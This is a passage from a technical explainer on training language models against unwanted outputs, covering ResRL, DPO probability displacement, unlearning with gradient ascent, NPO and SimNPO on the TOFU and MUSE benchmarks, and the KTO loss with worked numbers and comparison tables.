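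2. It finds the few directions along which a sample of these states varies most, which together form a subspace for correct reasoning.
3. It projects each token from a wrong answer onto that subspace and measures the part left over, called the residual.
4. It ranks the residuals within the group and scales each token's penalty between a minimum and the full amount.

A token that fits the subspace has a small residual and gets a light penalty, while a token unlike anything in the correct answers gets the full penalty. Computing the residual takes far less computation than comparing gradients token by token, and Lin and colleagues prove that a larger residual lowers an upper bound on the similarity between the two hidden states. The method needs at least one correct answer in the group to build its subspace, so it can't be used when every attempt fails.

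They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes and averaged accuracy over 16 attempts per problem on six mathematics benchmarks. Their "NSR" baseline is Weighted-REINFORCE, which also learns from correct answers.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Weighted-REINFORCE | ResRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.1% | 35.9% | 47.5% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 53.1% | 52.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 64.7% |

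ResRL's 9.4% advantage over NSR in the paper's abstract is a relative gain for the 4-billion-parameter model, equal to 4.9 percentage points. The other two model sizes gained 1.1 and 2.8 points. On the 2024 AIME, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 45.2%, compared with 38.5% for Weighted-REINFORCE, but on MATH500 it scored 77.8%, the same as before training. On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, ResRL averaged 43.2% and NSR averaged 32.8%.

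ResRL also adjusts rewards for length to discourage needlessly long outputs, so these comparisons measure the combined effect of its changes. The higher accuracy is consistent with the theory that tokens shared by correct and incorrect answers were being wrongly penalized, but it is indirect evidence. A direct test would track the log-probabilities of correct answers during training, as Ren and Sutherland did for DPO.

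### When a falling preferred probability is harmless

DPO has improved many widely used models even though displacement is common in DPO, so a drop in the preferred response's probability does not always mean the model has become worse. One reason is that few tasks require a particular wording. If a helpful reply becomes less likely because a slightly better phrasing has replaced it, the user loses nothing. The same was true when Llama's probability moved from *Yes* to *yes*.

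Some of the decline also follows from arithmetic. The average log-ratio of outputs sampled from the reference model is the negative of the KL divergence between the reference model and the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, so any change to the policy makes the reference model's own outputs less likely on average. Preferred outputs can still become more likely, because they are a selection and can rise while the average falls. They did rise in Razin and colleagues' low-similarity groups and under Gate-DPO. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts a version of the argument that concludes that DPO must always lower the preferred output's likelihood, which is too strong.

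The log-probability of a long output can also exaggerate the change, because it sums over every token. Im and colleagues found that most token log-ratios after DPO lay between −2.5 and +2.5, while the lowest in each output was typically around −10. If one token in a 200-token answer loses 10 nats and the other 199 gain 0.02 each, the whole answer becomes about 400 times less likely, even though nearly all of its tokens have become more likely. Im and colleagues suggest that this concentration of the loss in a few tokens explains how DPO can improve a model's writing while lowering the likelihood of the preferred examples. A drop in a single token could still matter if it changed the meaning, as losing the "not" in a refusal would.

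The danger is greatest when the two outputs in a pair are close in meaning and the alternatives are unacceptable, as with two refusals of the same unsafe request. The log-probabilities of the preferred outputs alone don't show whether probability has moved to unacceptable outputs or to harmless rephrasings. Sampling new replies does, and in the safety experiment counting refusals was enough. In mathematics, a model may stop using one correct derivation because another has become more likely, and this would not lower pass@1 on held-out problems.

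## NPO: limiting how far an output is pushed down

Plain training against an unwanted output pushes down hardest on tokens that are already rare, so the push needs a limit. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) weakens the push as the output's probability falls further below its starting value. NPO was designed to address weaknesses in earlier losses for training models against unwanted text.

### Unlikelihood training and gradient ascent

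Welleck and colleagues proposed unlikelihood training in 2019 to stop language models from repeating themselves. It lowers a token's probability $p_y$ by minimising $-\log(1-p_y)$. The loss reaches zero when the token has no probability left, so it cannot fall forever. A step of size $\eta$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,p_y, \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\,\frac{p_y\,p_i}{1-p_y} \quad (i \neq y)$$

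The penalised token's logit falls in proportion to the token's probability, so the effect shrinks as the token becomes rare. In the earlier four-token example, a step of size 1 against token A, which has probability 0.60, would lower its logit by 0.60. The same step against token D, which has probability 0.02, would lower its logit by 0.02. Flipping the sign of the SFT loss lowered the logit more for the rarer token, by 0.98 for D compared with 0.40 for A.

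This limit works for single tokens but not for whole outputs. Replacing $p_y$ with $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ weights the gradient of the output's log-probability by $\pi_\theta/(1-\pi_\theta)$, which is tiny for long texts, even memorised ones. If each token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003, so the model would barely change. Applying the loss to each token separately makes the updates larger again, but it also penalises every likely token in the text, including words such as "the".

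In unlearning, the *forget set* contains the texts to remove, and the *retain set* contains the rest of the training data. Researchers relied mostly on gradient ascent, which minimises the average log-probability of the forget set. Training lowered the prediction loss on these texts, so raising it again should roughly undo the training.

The loss has no lower bound, and the downward push on an output does not weaken as the output becomes unlikely, so the model moves away from its starting point at a roughly constant rate for as long as training continues. The model's other text also deteriorates, because the same parameters produce it.

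Zhang and colleagues call this *catastrophic collapse*. When they used gradient ascent to make a model forget 5% of its fine-tuning data, its general performance soon dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish. Forgetting improved briefly and then got worse too, because gradient ascent overshoots the goal of unlearning, which is a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the text. Such a model would still give an author's true birthplace some ordinary probability, but gradient ascent pushes the probability far below that level.

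Stopping early can avoid the collapse, but the right moment is hard to predict. When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a model forget 1% of the data, the results were best at the sixth step and then declined sharply. They found no clear pattern in the best stopping time across tasks.

### Deleting the preferred output from DPO

The DPO loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta(\rho_w-\rho_l))$, where $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected outputs. A request to forget something supplies only the rejected output. Zhang and colleagues therefore delete $\rho_w$ and multiply the loss by $2/\beta$, which gives NPO:

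$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log\sigma(-\beta\rho)\big] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the log-ratio of the text to forget, and the reference model is the model before unlearning. Deleting $\rho_w$ has the same effect as setting it to zero, as if each unwanted text were paired with a preferred text whose probability never changed. The loss cannot go below zero, which it approaches as the unwanted text becomes less likely.

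The gradient shows how the brake works:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[W\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad W = 2\,\sigma(\beta\rho)$$

Without $W$, this is the gradient used in gradient ascent. NPO thus pushes each text in the same direction as gradient ascent, but scales the push according to how far the text's probability has already fallen.

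| Log-ratio (nats) | Weight at β = 0.01 | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.00009 |
| −30 | 0.85 | 0.09 | Almost 0 |
| −50 | 0.76 | 0.013 | Almost 0 |

At the start of training the log-ratio is 0 and the weight is 1, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight has fallen by nearly half when the log-ratio reaches −10 nats, and almost to zero at −50. A drop of 10 nats makes the whole answer about 22,000 times less likely, but spread evenly over 50 tokens it is only 0.2 nats per token, which leaves each token with about 82% of its former probability.

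A smaller $\beta$ weakens the brake. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\beta\rho$ does too, and the weight becomes 1 at every log-ratio. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO then turns into gradient ascent. Expanding the loss for small $\beta$ shows why:

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta\rho}\big) \approx \frac{2}{\beta}\log 2 + \rho + \frac{\beta\rho^2}{4}$$

The first term is a constant, so it doesn't affect training. The second is the gradient ascent loss for that text, apart from another constant. The third limits how far the text's probability is pushed down, and it goes to zero as $\beta$ does.

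### Slower divergence

NPO slows the fall of an output's probability but never stops it, since the weight is always above zero. Suppose a step at full weight lowers an output's log-probability by one nat, and nothing else changes it. Gradient ascent then takes 10, 50 and 100 steps to lower it by 10, 50 and 100 nats, while NPO with $\beta=0.1$ takes roughly 14, 760 and 110,000 steps.

Zhang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for logistic regression, a simple classifier with two classes. The model's distance from its starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but logarithmically under NPO, which they call exponentially slower divergence. The proof assumes that the examples to forget barely overlap, so that training on one hardly affects another. Texts share words, grammar and subject matter, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the same rates for language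 models.

Measurements on language models follow the predicted pattern. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tracked the KL divergence between a 7-billion-parameter model and its original version during unlearning. The divergence grew roughly logarithmically under NPO and much faster under gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues found that the best unlearned models had moved a moderate distance on the forget set, which counts against earlier methods that tried to make that distance as large as possible.

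NPO's weight depends on the log-ratio, which measures how much an output's probability has changed since the start of training, so it doesn't account for how likely the output was to begin with. An output that was already very unlikely is still pushed down at full strength at first, and the squeezing effect is strongest for such outputs. NPO is safer when the model has memorised the text well, as is usual in unlearning.

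### Forgetting fictitious authors

The standard test of these methods is TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which Maini and colleagues released in 2024. It contains 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each, all written by GPT-4. Because the authors don't exist, a model can know about them only from fine-tuning on this data. Researchers can therefore easily produce the ideal result for comparison by fine-tuning a second copy of the model on the retain set alone.

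Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on data about all 200 TOFU authors, then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). They ran unlearning for ten epochs and averaged the results over five runs. TOFU has two main scores.

*Forget quality* compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. For each question about a forgotten author, it divides the average probability of five wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct answer, after adjusting for length. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then checks whether these ratios have the same distribution in both models, and its p-value is the score. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A model fails if it still retains the correct answers or if it makes them extremely unlikely.

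*Model utility* is the harmonic mean of nine scores on the retained authors, real authors and general facts, so it is low if any one score is low.

With 1% of the data to forget, some older methods passed the 0.05 threshold, and three versions of NPO came close to a perfect score. This setting is also the easiest to pass because the test uses only 40 questions about 2 authors, so it can miss real differences. With 5% to forget, only NPO-based methods passed. With 10%, NPO with an added loss on the retain set was the only method to pass while keeping most of the model's utility.

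Fan and colleagues repeated the 5% and 10% tasks with the same model. They always combined NPO with the retain loss, which is ordinary SFT on the retain set.

| Method | Forget quality, 5% | Utility, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Utility, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000000002 | 0.00 | Almost 0 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.000000004 | 0.56 | Almost 0 | 0.54 |
| Training on "I don't know" | 0.000000002 | 0.57 | Almost 0 | 0.54 |
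| NPO with retain loss | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

The original model's utility was 0.62, so NPO appears to have lowered this average only slightly, but its components fell unevenly. On the 5% task, ROUGE, which measures overlap with the reference answer's wording, fell from 0.98 to 0.47 for retained authors, but only from 0.93 to 0.91 for real authors and from 0.91 to 0.90 for general facts. NPO therefore damaged much of what the model knew about the retained fictitious authors, whose questions and answers closely resemble the forgotten ones, but left less related knowledge nearly intact.

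The methods also affected the models' answers in different ways. When asked about forgotten authors, models trained with gradient ascent tended to repeat words or write nonsense. Those trained to prefer "I don't know", through SFT or DPO, often gave that answer to common-sense questions too. NPO with the retain loss produced fluent answers about the forgotten authors, in the right format but with wrong facts. This counts as success on TOFU, because a model never trained on these authors would also guess. But it could be a poor outcome for a real person who had asked a company to delete their data, because the model would now invent details about them.

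### What the retain loss adds

The retain loss alone does not prevent collapse, because gradient ascent with the same retain loss still failed on forget quality. The difference comes from how NPO weakens its push on an output as that output becomes less likely. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small synthetic classifier with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to keep. Gradient ascent increasingly damaged predictions on the examples to keep as training went on, with or without the retain loss. With the retain loss, NPO's damage rose slowly and then levelled off. NPO also beat gradient ascent when neither method used the retain set.

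The retain loss matters more as the forget set grows. Zhang and colleagues varied its weight from 0 to 5 on the 10% task while keeping the weight of NPO at 1. Utility rose steadily. Forget quality also rose until the weight reached about 2, then fell as the retain loss overwhelmed NPO. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the format and grammar of the answers while NPO removes the facts, and that together they bring the model closer to the retrained one.

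Zhang and colleagues claim that NPO can make a model forget half the data or more, but this result depends heavily on the retain loss. With equal weights on the forget and retain losses, NPO passed the threshold when forgetting 20% and 30% of the data, but its forget quality at 50% was only about 0.001. It passed at 50% after they raised the retain weight to 5, and at 90% with a weight of 12, with utility above 0.55 in both cases. At those weights, much of the training signal is ordinary SFT on the authors the model should remember. They also measured forgetting on only the 20 authors in the standard 10% task, even when the model had to forget many more.

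### SimNPO and the problem with the reference model

Fan and colleagues, who include three of NPO's inventors, argue that NPO uses the wrong reference point. NPO measures how far an output's probability has fallen below its probability under the original model, but the original model learned some texts much better than others. Some texts' probabilities should therefore fall further than others', and NPO cannot account for this.

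They tested this by splitting the 5% forget set in two. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set and only the first half, then used NPO to unlearn both halves. Forget quality was 0.47 on the half the model had not been fine-tuned on and 0.00 on the half it had memorised.

Fan and colleagues attribute this to NPO giving strongly memorised text a smaller weight. Every text has a weight of 1 at the start, when the log-ratio is zero, so the difference must develop during training. Suppose the original model gives a memorised answer a log-probability of −2, and a retrained model would give it −60. Its log-probability must fall by 58 nats, and with $\beta=0.1$ its weight shrinks to 0.006 along the way. An answer that the original model never learned may start near −60 and not need to fall, yet NPO pushes it down at nearly full strength.

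Length causes a similar imbalance. A long answer's log-probability sums over more tokens, so the same training lowers it faster. On the shorter half of the answers in the 5% task, NPO reached a forget quality of 0.58, compared with 0.81 on the longer half. Fan and colleagues also note that the weight is close to 1 for every text during the first epoch. NPO therefore begins much like gradient ascent, and the model can lose much of its utility before the weight falls enough to slow the updates.

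Their replacement, SimNPO, removes the reference model and divides the log-probability by the number of tokens $|y|$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

They borrowed this form from SimPO, a version of DPO without a reference model. The constant $\gamma$ demands a stricter degree of forgetting when it is above zero, but zero gave the best balance in their tests. The weight on each text then becomes

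$$W' = \frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2\,\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+\bar p^{\,\beta}}$$

where $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, as in Gate-DPO. With $\beta=2.5$, the second factor is 0.87 for an answer whose typical token has a probability of 0.9, and 0.006 for one whose typical token has a probability of 0.1. SimNPO thus leaves text alone if the model already finds it unlikely, whereas NPO would start with a weight of 1 in both cases.

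On the split forget set, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.70 on both halves, with a model utility of 0.57, compared with 0.49 for NPO. On the standard 5% task, it scored 0.99 for forget quality and 0.58 for utility. On the 10% task, it scored 0.45 for forget quality and 0.62 for utility, so the model lost no measurable utility. SimNPO also needed far less weight on the retain loss. Fan and colleagues searched weights of 0.05 to 0.25 for SimNPO and 0.5 to 1.5 for NPO.

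Some of the improvement comes from dividing by length. As $\beta$ approaches zero, SimNPO becomes gradient ascent with each text weighted by $1/|y|$, and even this version forgot much better than ordinary gradient ascent when both used the retain loss. But SimNPO's measure is also flawed, because absolute probability doesn't distinguish a sentence the model memorised from one that is easy to guess.

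### Where NPO ranks in later comparisons

By 2025, researchers had proposed many unlearning methods, each with its own tests, which made published results hard to compare. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on TOFU, with 27 tuning trials each. They combined ten measurements into three scores: memorisation (higher means the model has forgotten more), privacy (whether statistical tests can detect that the model was trained on the data) and utility. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three.

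| Model | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| DPO toward "I don't know" | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

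RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the forget set, and UNDIAL trains the model on an adjusted version of its own predictions. SimNPO ranked first and NPO far behind, entirely because of NPO's privacy score. Without that score, the harmonic mean would be 0.68 for NPO and 0.48 for SimNPO. That ranking would be misleading because the retrained model scores only 0.31 on memorisation. SimNPO nearly matches it, while NPO, at 0.52, has made the answers less likely than they are under a model that never saw them. Statistical tests can detect such unusually low probabilities.

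NPO's poor result may be due partly to its settings as well as its loss. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by memorisation and utility alone, since measuring privacy requires a retrained model that a real developer would not have. This favours settings that make the model forget too much. They also warn that other ways of combining the scores produce very different rankings.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, compared eleven methods and came to nearly the opposite conclusion about NPO's strengths. They measured forgetting and retention by whether the model's answers contained the right names and other specifics. A third score, robustness to leakage, measures how hard it is for an outsider who sees only the model's text to notice that something has been unlearned. Higher is better in every column. These results are for an 8-billion-parameter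 Llama 3 model made to forget 10% of TOFU.

| Method | Forgetting | Retention | Robustness to leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| NPO | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| SimNPO | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| RMU | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.48 |

NPO leaked little here but lost much of the knowledge it should have kept. Its retention was even lower when there was less to forget, at 0.42 for 5% of the authors and 0.32 for 1%. DPO and RMU kept almost all of that knowledge, but their answers about the forgotten authors revealed that unlearning had taken place.

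The conflict with OpenUnlearning comes largely from differences in what the two comparisons measured. Dorna and colleagues' privacy tests use the model's probabilities, which NPO clearly alters, while Tiwary and colleagues' leakage test uses only its written answers. Their retention score also focuses on specific facts, and Fan and colleagues had already found that NPO most damages the model's recall of facts about the retained authors.

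In Tiwary and colleagues' results, SimNPO has a small advantage over NPO on TOFU, but the advantage often disappears on MUSE, a benchmark in which a model must forget either a collection of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. On the news articles, NPO scored 0.91 for forgetting and SimNPO 0.49, with similar retention (0.60 and 0.62). On the books, NPO did better on both scores. Fan and colleagues had found SimNPO better on both MUSE tasks, so the ranking of the two methods still depends on the data, the measures and the tuning.

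*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) also criticises NPO for penalising every word in an answer to be forgotten, although only a few carry the private information. In "She was born in Lisbon", for example, only "Lisbon" needs to be forgotten. In the paper's test on the 5% task, NPO reduced the model's utility from 0.76 to 0.11. Fan and colleagues, using NPO with a retain loss, reported a much smaller drop, from 0.62 to 0.57. The different starting values suggest that the two experiments used different models or measures, but the difference between the drops also fits other evidence that NPO is sensitive to its settings.

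Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 to mark the unwanted words and applied NPO only to those. Utility still fell by 74%, because the general words became less likely even though the loss no longer penalised them. Adding an SFT loss on the general words slowed the decline. They then replaced the NPO term with a loss on the unwanted tokens' logits:

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_{\text{ref}}-z_\theta)\big)$$

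where $z_{\text{ref}}$ and $z_\theta$ are the average logits of the unwanted tokens before and during unlearning. A loss on a token's probability can also be reduced by raising the logits of other tokens, which is how squeezing arises. If only the unwanted token's logit falls, all other tokens gain probability by the same factor and keep their relative order. The separation is imperfect in a real model, since all the logits depend on the same hidden embedding. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless report about the same forget quality as NPO with much higher utility.

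### Removed or only suppressed?

A model can still retain information after the probability of one particular answer has become low. In the MUSE results in Fan and colleagues' paper, NPO on the news articles reduced the model's score for reproducing the text word for word from 58.3 to 2.5, well below the retrained model's 20.8. The score on questions about the articles' content fell only from 62.9 to 56.9, compared with 33.3 for the retrained model, so NPO had blocked the wording but left most of the facts. SimNPO reduced the question score to 44.8, still well above the retrained model's.

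Rewording the question can have a similar effect. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which simple rewording raised some supposedly unlearned models' scores tenfold. They also cite evidence that compressing a model's weights to lower precision can undo apparent unlearning, even without using any of the forgotten data. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) therefore examines a model's internal activations as well as its answers.

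Tiwary and colleagues' own method unintentionally shows how little the usual scores reveal about removal. It keeps the original model in use and adds the unlearned model as a filter. The original model drafts an answer, and the system compares the draft's log-probability under the two models. If the draft is much more likely under the original, the system rejects it, blocks the words it contained and tries again. Combined with NPO on the 10% TOFU task, this raised the forgetting score from 0.87 to 0.92, retention from 0.60 to 0.98 and robustness to leakage from 0.87 to 1.00, even though the model that writes the answers still contains all the memorised data.

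Their filter works because NPO leaves a distinct trace. The filter compares the negative of NPO's log-ratio, averaged over tokens. This quantity perfectly separated forgotten from retained TOFU data for NPO. Tiwary and colleagues consider this trace useful evidence that a company has honoured a deletion request. They also warn that anyone with access to the model's weights might use it to recover the deleted data, and they advise against their method for models whose weights are public.

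Further training is a harder test of unlearning. When Fan and colleagues retrained unlearned models on a fifth of the forgotten TOFU questions, forget quality declined for both NPO and SimNPO, but more slowly for SimNPO. NPO was especially vulnerable to retraining on short answers, which it had also been less effective at removing in the first place.

Such experiments need a control, because training on forgotten material could teach it again. Dorna and colleagues give the same extra training to a control model that never saw the forget set, and divide its gain by the unlearned model's gain. If the control gains 10 points and the unlearned model gains 20, the ratio is 0.5, which suggests that the unlearned model had kept some of the material. Across about 400 models from eight methods, including NPO, the ratio was 0.48 when they measured knowledge by ROUGE. It was 0.68 by a stricter measure,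 which counts how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest. Many of the unlearned models regained the forgotten answers faster than the control could learn them.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) also examines further training of models unlearned with NPO and RMU. It uses Phi-1.5 and 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the TOFU authors. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it could not have learned about the authors in pretraining. The paper questions whether current tests can establish that unlearning has worked. Overall, the evidence suggests that NPO makes a model much less likely to produce the unwanted text in ordinary use but doesn't reliably remove the underlying information.

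### Learning from text seen only as a negative example

In unlearning, the model has already learned the unwanted text. Developers sometimes also train against examples that are new to the model, such as a leaked password or a security flaw found in testing. The model may have to learn to recognise a specific text in order to make it unlikely, so negative training might teach the model the text it is meant to suppress.

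*Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) showed that this can happen. The experiment used Pythia-160M, a small language model, and random passwords of 16 tokens drawn from a set of 26. Roger used DPO to train the model to prefer new random passwords to 2,560 fixed ones, each of which appeared 60 times as a rejected output. The prompts in this training always contained the word "regular". He then trained the model to produce 95% of the rejected passwords when the prompt contained "reverse" instead. The remaining 5% never appeared as a desired output.

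The experiment tested whether the model would also produce those held-out passwords after "reverse". At the best point in training, it gave their tokens an average probability of about 4.3%, which is 13% above the chance level of 3.8%. The effect was consistent over eight runs, and there was no such gain for passwords that the model had not seen repeatedly. The model had therefore stored information about the held-out passwords while learning to avoid them, then used it in a new context.

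The effect is very small. Over 16 tokens, a 13% gain per token makes the correct password about seven times as likely as a random guess, but the password is still far too unlikely to appear by chance. To produce the effect, Roger had to use the two different prompt words and freeze the weights in half of the network during the first round of DPO. It appeared only in some Pythia models, and only when the held-out passwords made up less than a quarter of the rejected ones.

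Roger's experiment used DPO, which also learns from preferred outputs, so it doesn't show how often NPO would have the same effect. NPO's shrinking weight does not rule out the effect, because a model can recognise a text well enough to avoid it long before the weight becomes small. Roger notes another risk that needs no special training. Someone who can see a model's probabilities might spot a secret because its tokens are abnormally unlikely. If the model does not already know a secret, leaving it out of the training data is safer than using it as a negative sample.

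## KTO: learning from single outputs labelled good or bad

NPO needs a separate retain loss to learn from good text. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from both good and bad outputs with a single loss, and each output needs only its own label, such as a user's thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply.

### The idea from prospect theory

The method takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people choose between gambles. In this theory people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. Losses also weigh more than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version gives an outcome $z$ the value

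$$v(z) = \begin{cases} (z-z_0)^{0.88} & \text{if } z \ge z_0 \\ -2.25\,(z_0-z)^{0.88} & \text{if } z < z_0 \end{cases}$$

where $z_0$ is the reference point and the two constants are medians from experiments with real people. A gain of $100 is worth about 58 and a loss of $100 about −129, so a typical person would refuse a coin toss between the two. A gain of $200 is worth about 106, which is less than twice 58.

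Ethayarajh and colleagues replace money with the log-ratio of an output. They show that the DPO loss fits a general version of this pattern, with the rejected output's log-ratio as the reference point. They also found a hint that pairs might be unnecessary. When they ran a simplified PPO on fixed data, with a reward of +1 for every preferred output and −1 for every rejected one, it matched DPO on all their models except the largest, Llama-30B. This method was sensitive to its settings, and KTO was their attempt to improve on it.

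### The loss, piece by piece

The KTO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(\rho-z_0)) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0-\rho)) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

Here $\rho$ is the output's log-ratio, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights of desirable and undesirable outputs. The first term, $\lambda_y$, is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$ depending on the output's label, and only keeps the loss from going below zero. The sigmoid $\sigma$ replaces prospect theory's power function, which made training numerically unstable. Like the power function, the sigmoid flattens out for large gains and losses.

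Suppose both weights are 1, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference point is 2 nats. A good output with a log-ratio of 12 has a loss of 0.27. A bad output with the same log-ratio has a loss of 0.73, which falls to 0.27 if training lowers its log-ratio to −8.

In DPO, each preferred output has its own rejected partner to serve as a reference point. KTO has no partners, so Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge a reply against everything the model might have written. That makes $z_0$ the average log-ratio of the policy's own outputs, which is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Sampling new outputs at every step would be slow, so they estimate it from the outputs already in the batch. They pair each prompt with the answer to the next prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero:

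$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of examples and the last prompt takes the first answer. If three mismatched pairs have log-ratios of +3, −1 and +4, the estimate is 2. If they have −3, −1 and +1, it is 0. The correctly matched answers would be a poor guide, because people have often picked them for being unusually good or bad. The estimate is biased, and no gradient flows through it. It only shifts the point around which the sigmoid is centred.

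The reference point discourages indiscriminate increases in likelihood. If the model makes a good answer more likely by favouring its style after every prompt, the mismatched pairs become more likely too, $z_0$ rises, and the loss barely improves. There is no matching correction when the model makes every answer less likely, because the estimate cannot go below zero. This reduces the loss on bad answers, but it is discouraged because the loss on good answers increases.

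The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the sigmoid flattens. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 0.1 in most cases, less for a model already trained on the same data, and up to 0.5 for one that already performs very well. The learning rate matters more than any other setting. The best value for KTO is usually two to ten times the best value for DPO. If the learning rate is too high, the log-ratios of good outputs fall along with those of bad ones.

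### A push that fades on both sides

For a bad output, the gradient of the loss is

$$\lambda_U\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\,\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad u = \beta(\rho-z_0)$$

For a good output, the sign flips and $\lambda_D$ replaces $\lambda_U$. The product $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$ is the slope of the sigmoid, which is largest when the log-ratio equals the reference point and approaches zero as the log-ratio moves away from it in either direction. NPO's weight, $2\sigma(\beta\rho)$, approaches zero only as the log-ratio becomes very negative, and grows towards 2 as it becomes very positive. The table compares the two weights for a bad output, with $\beta = 0.1$, a reference point of zero, and both weights scaled to 1 at a log-ratio of zero.

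| Log-ratio of the bad output (nats) | KTO weight | NPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| −20 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +20 | 0.42 | 1.76 |
| +50 | 0.03 | 1.99 |

In the upper rows, KTO's updates shrink as the bad output becomes less likely, as they do in NPO. In the lower rows, the bad output has become much more likely during training. NPO then lowers its probability more strongly, while KTO does very little to lower it.

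Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this often helps, because human feedback contains many mistakes. Suppose a user accidentally presses thumbs-down on a good reply. Training on similar replies with correct labels makes this one more likely too, which raises its log-ratio and gradually reduces the influence of the wrong label.

But the same can happen to a real mistake. Suppose a wrong solution to a maths problem differs from many correct ones by a single minus sign. Training on the correct solutions also makes the wrong one more likely. If its log-ratio ends up 40 nats above the reference point, its weight is only 7% of the maximum. KTO treats this solution the same as a correct one mislabelled as bad, because the gradient depends on the label and the log-ratio, which are the same in both cases. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may fail to learn from hard but necessary examples,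 and suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data. With $\beta = 0.01$, the weight at 40 nats is 96% of the maximum. However, a bad output 40 nats *below* the reference point then gets the same weight, so training also pushes harder on bad outputs that are already unlikely.

The protection against wrong labels also takes time to develop. All log-ratios are zero at the start, so every label of the same kind has the same weight, whether right or wrong. For the same reason, mistakes that the reference model often makes are penalized at full strength at first.

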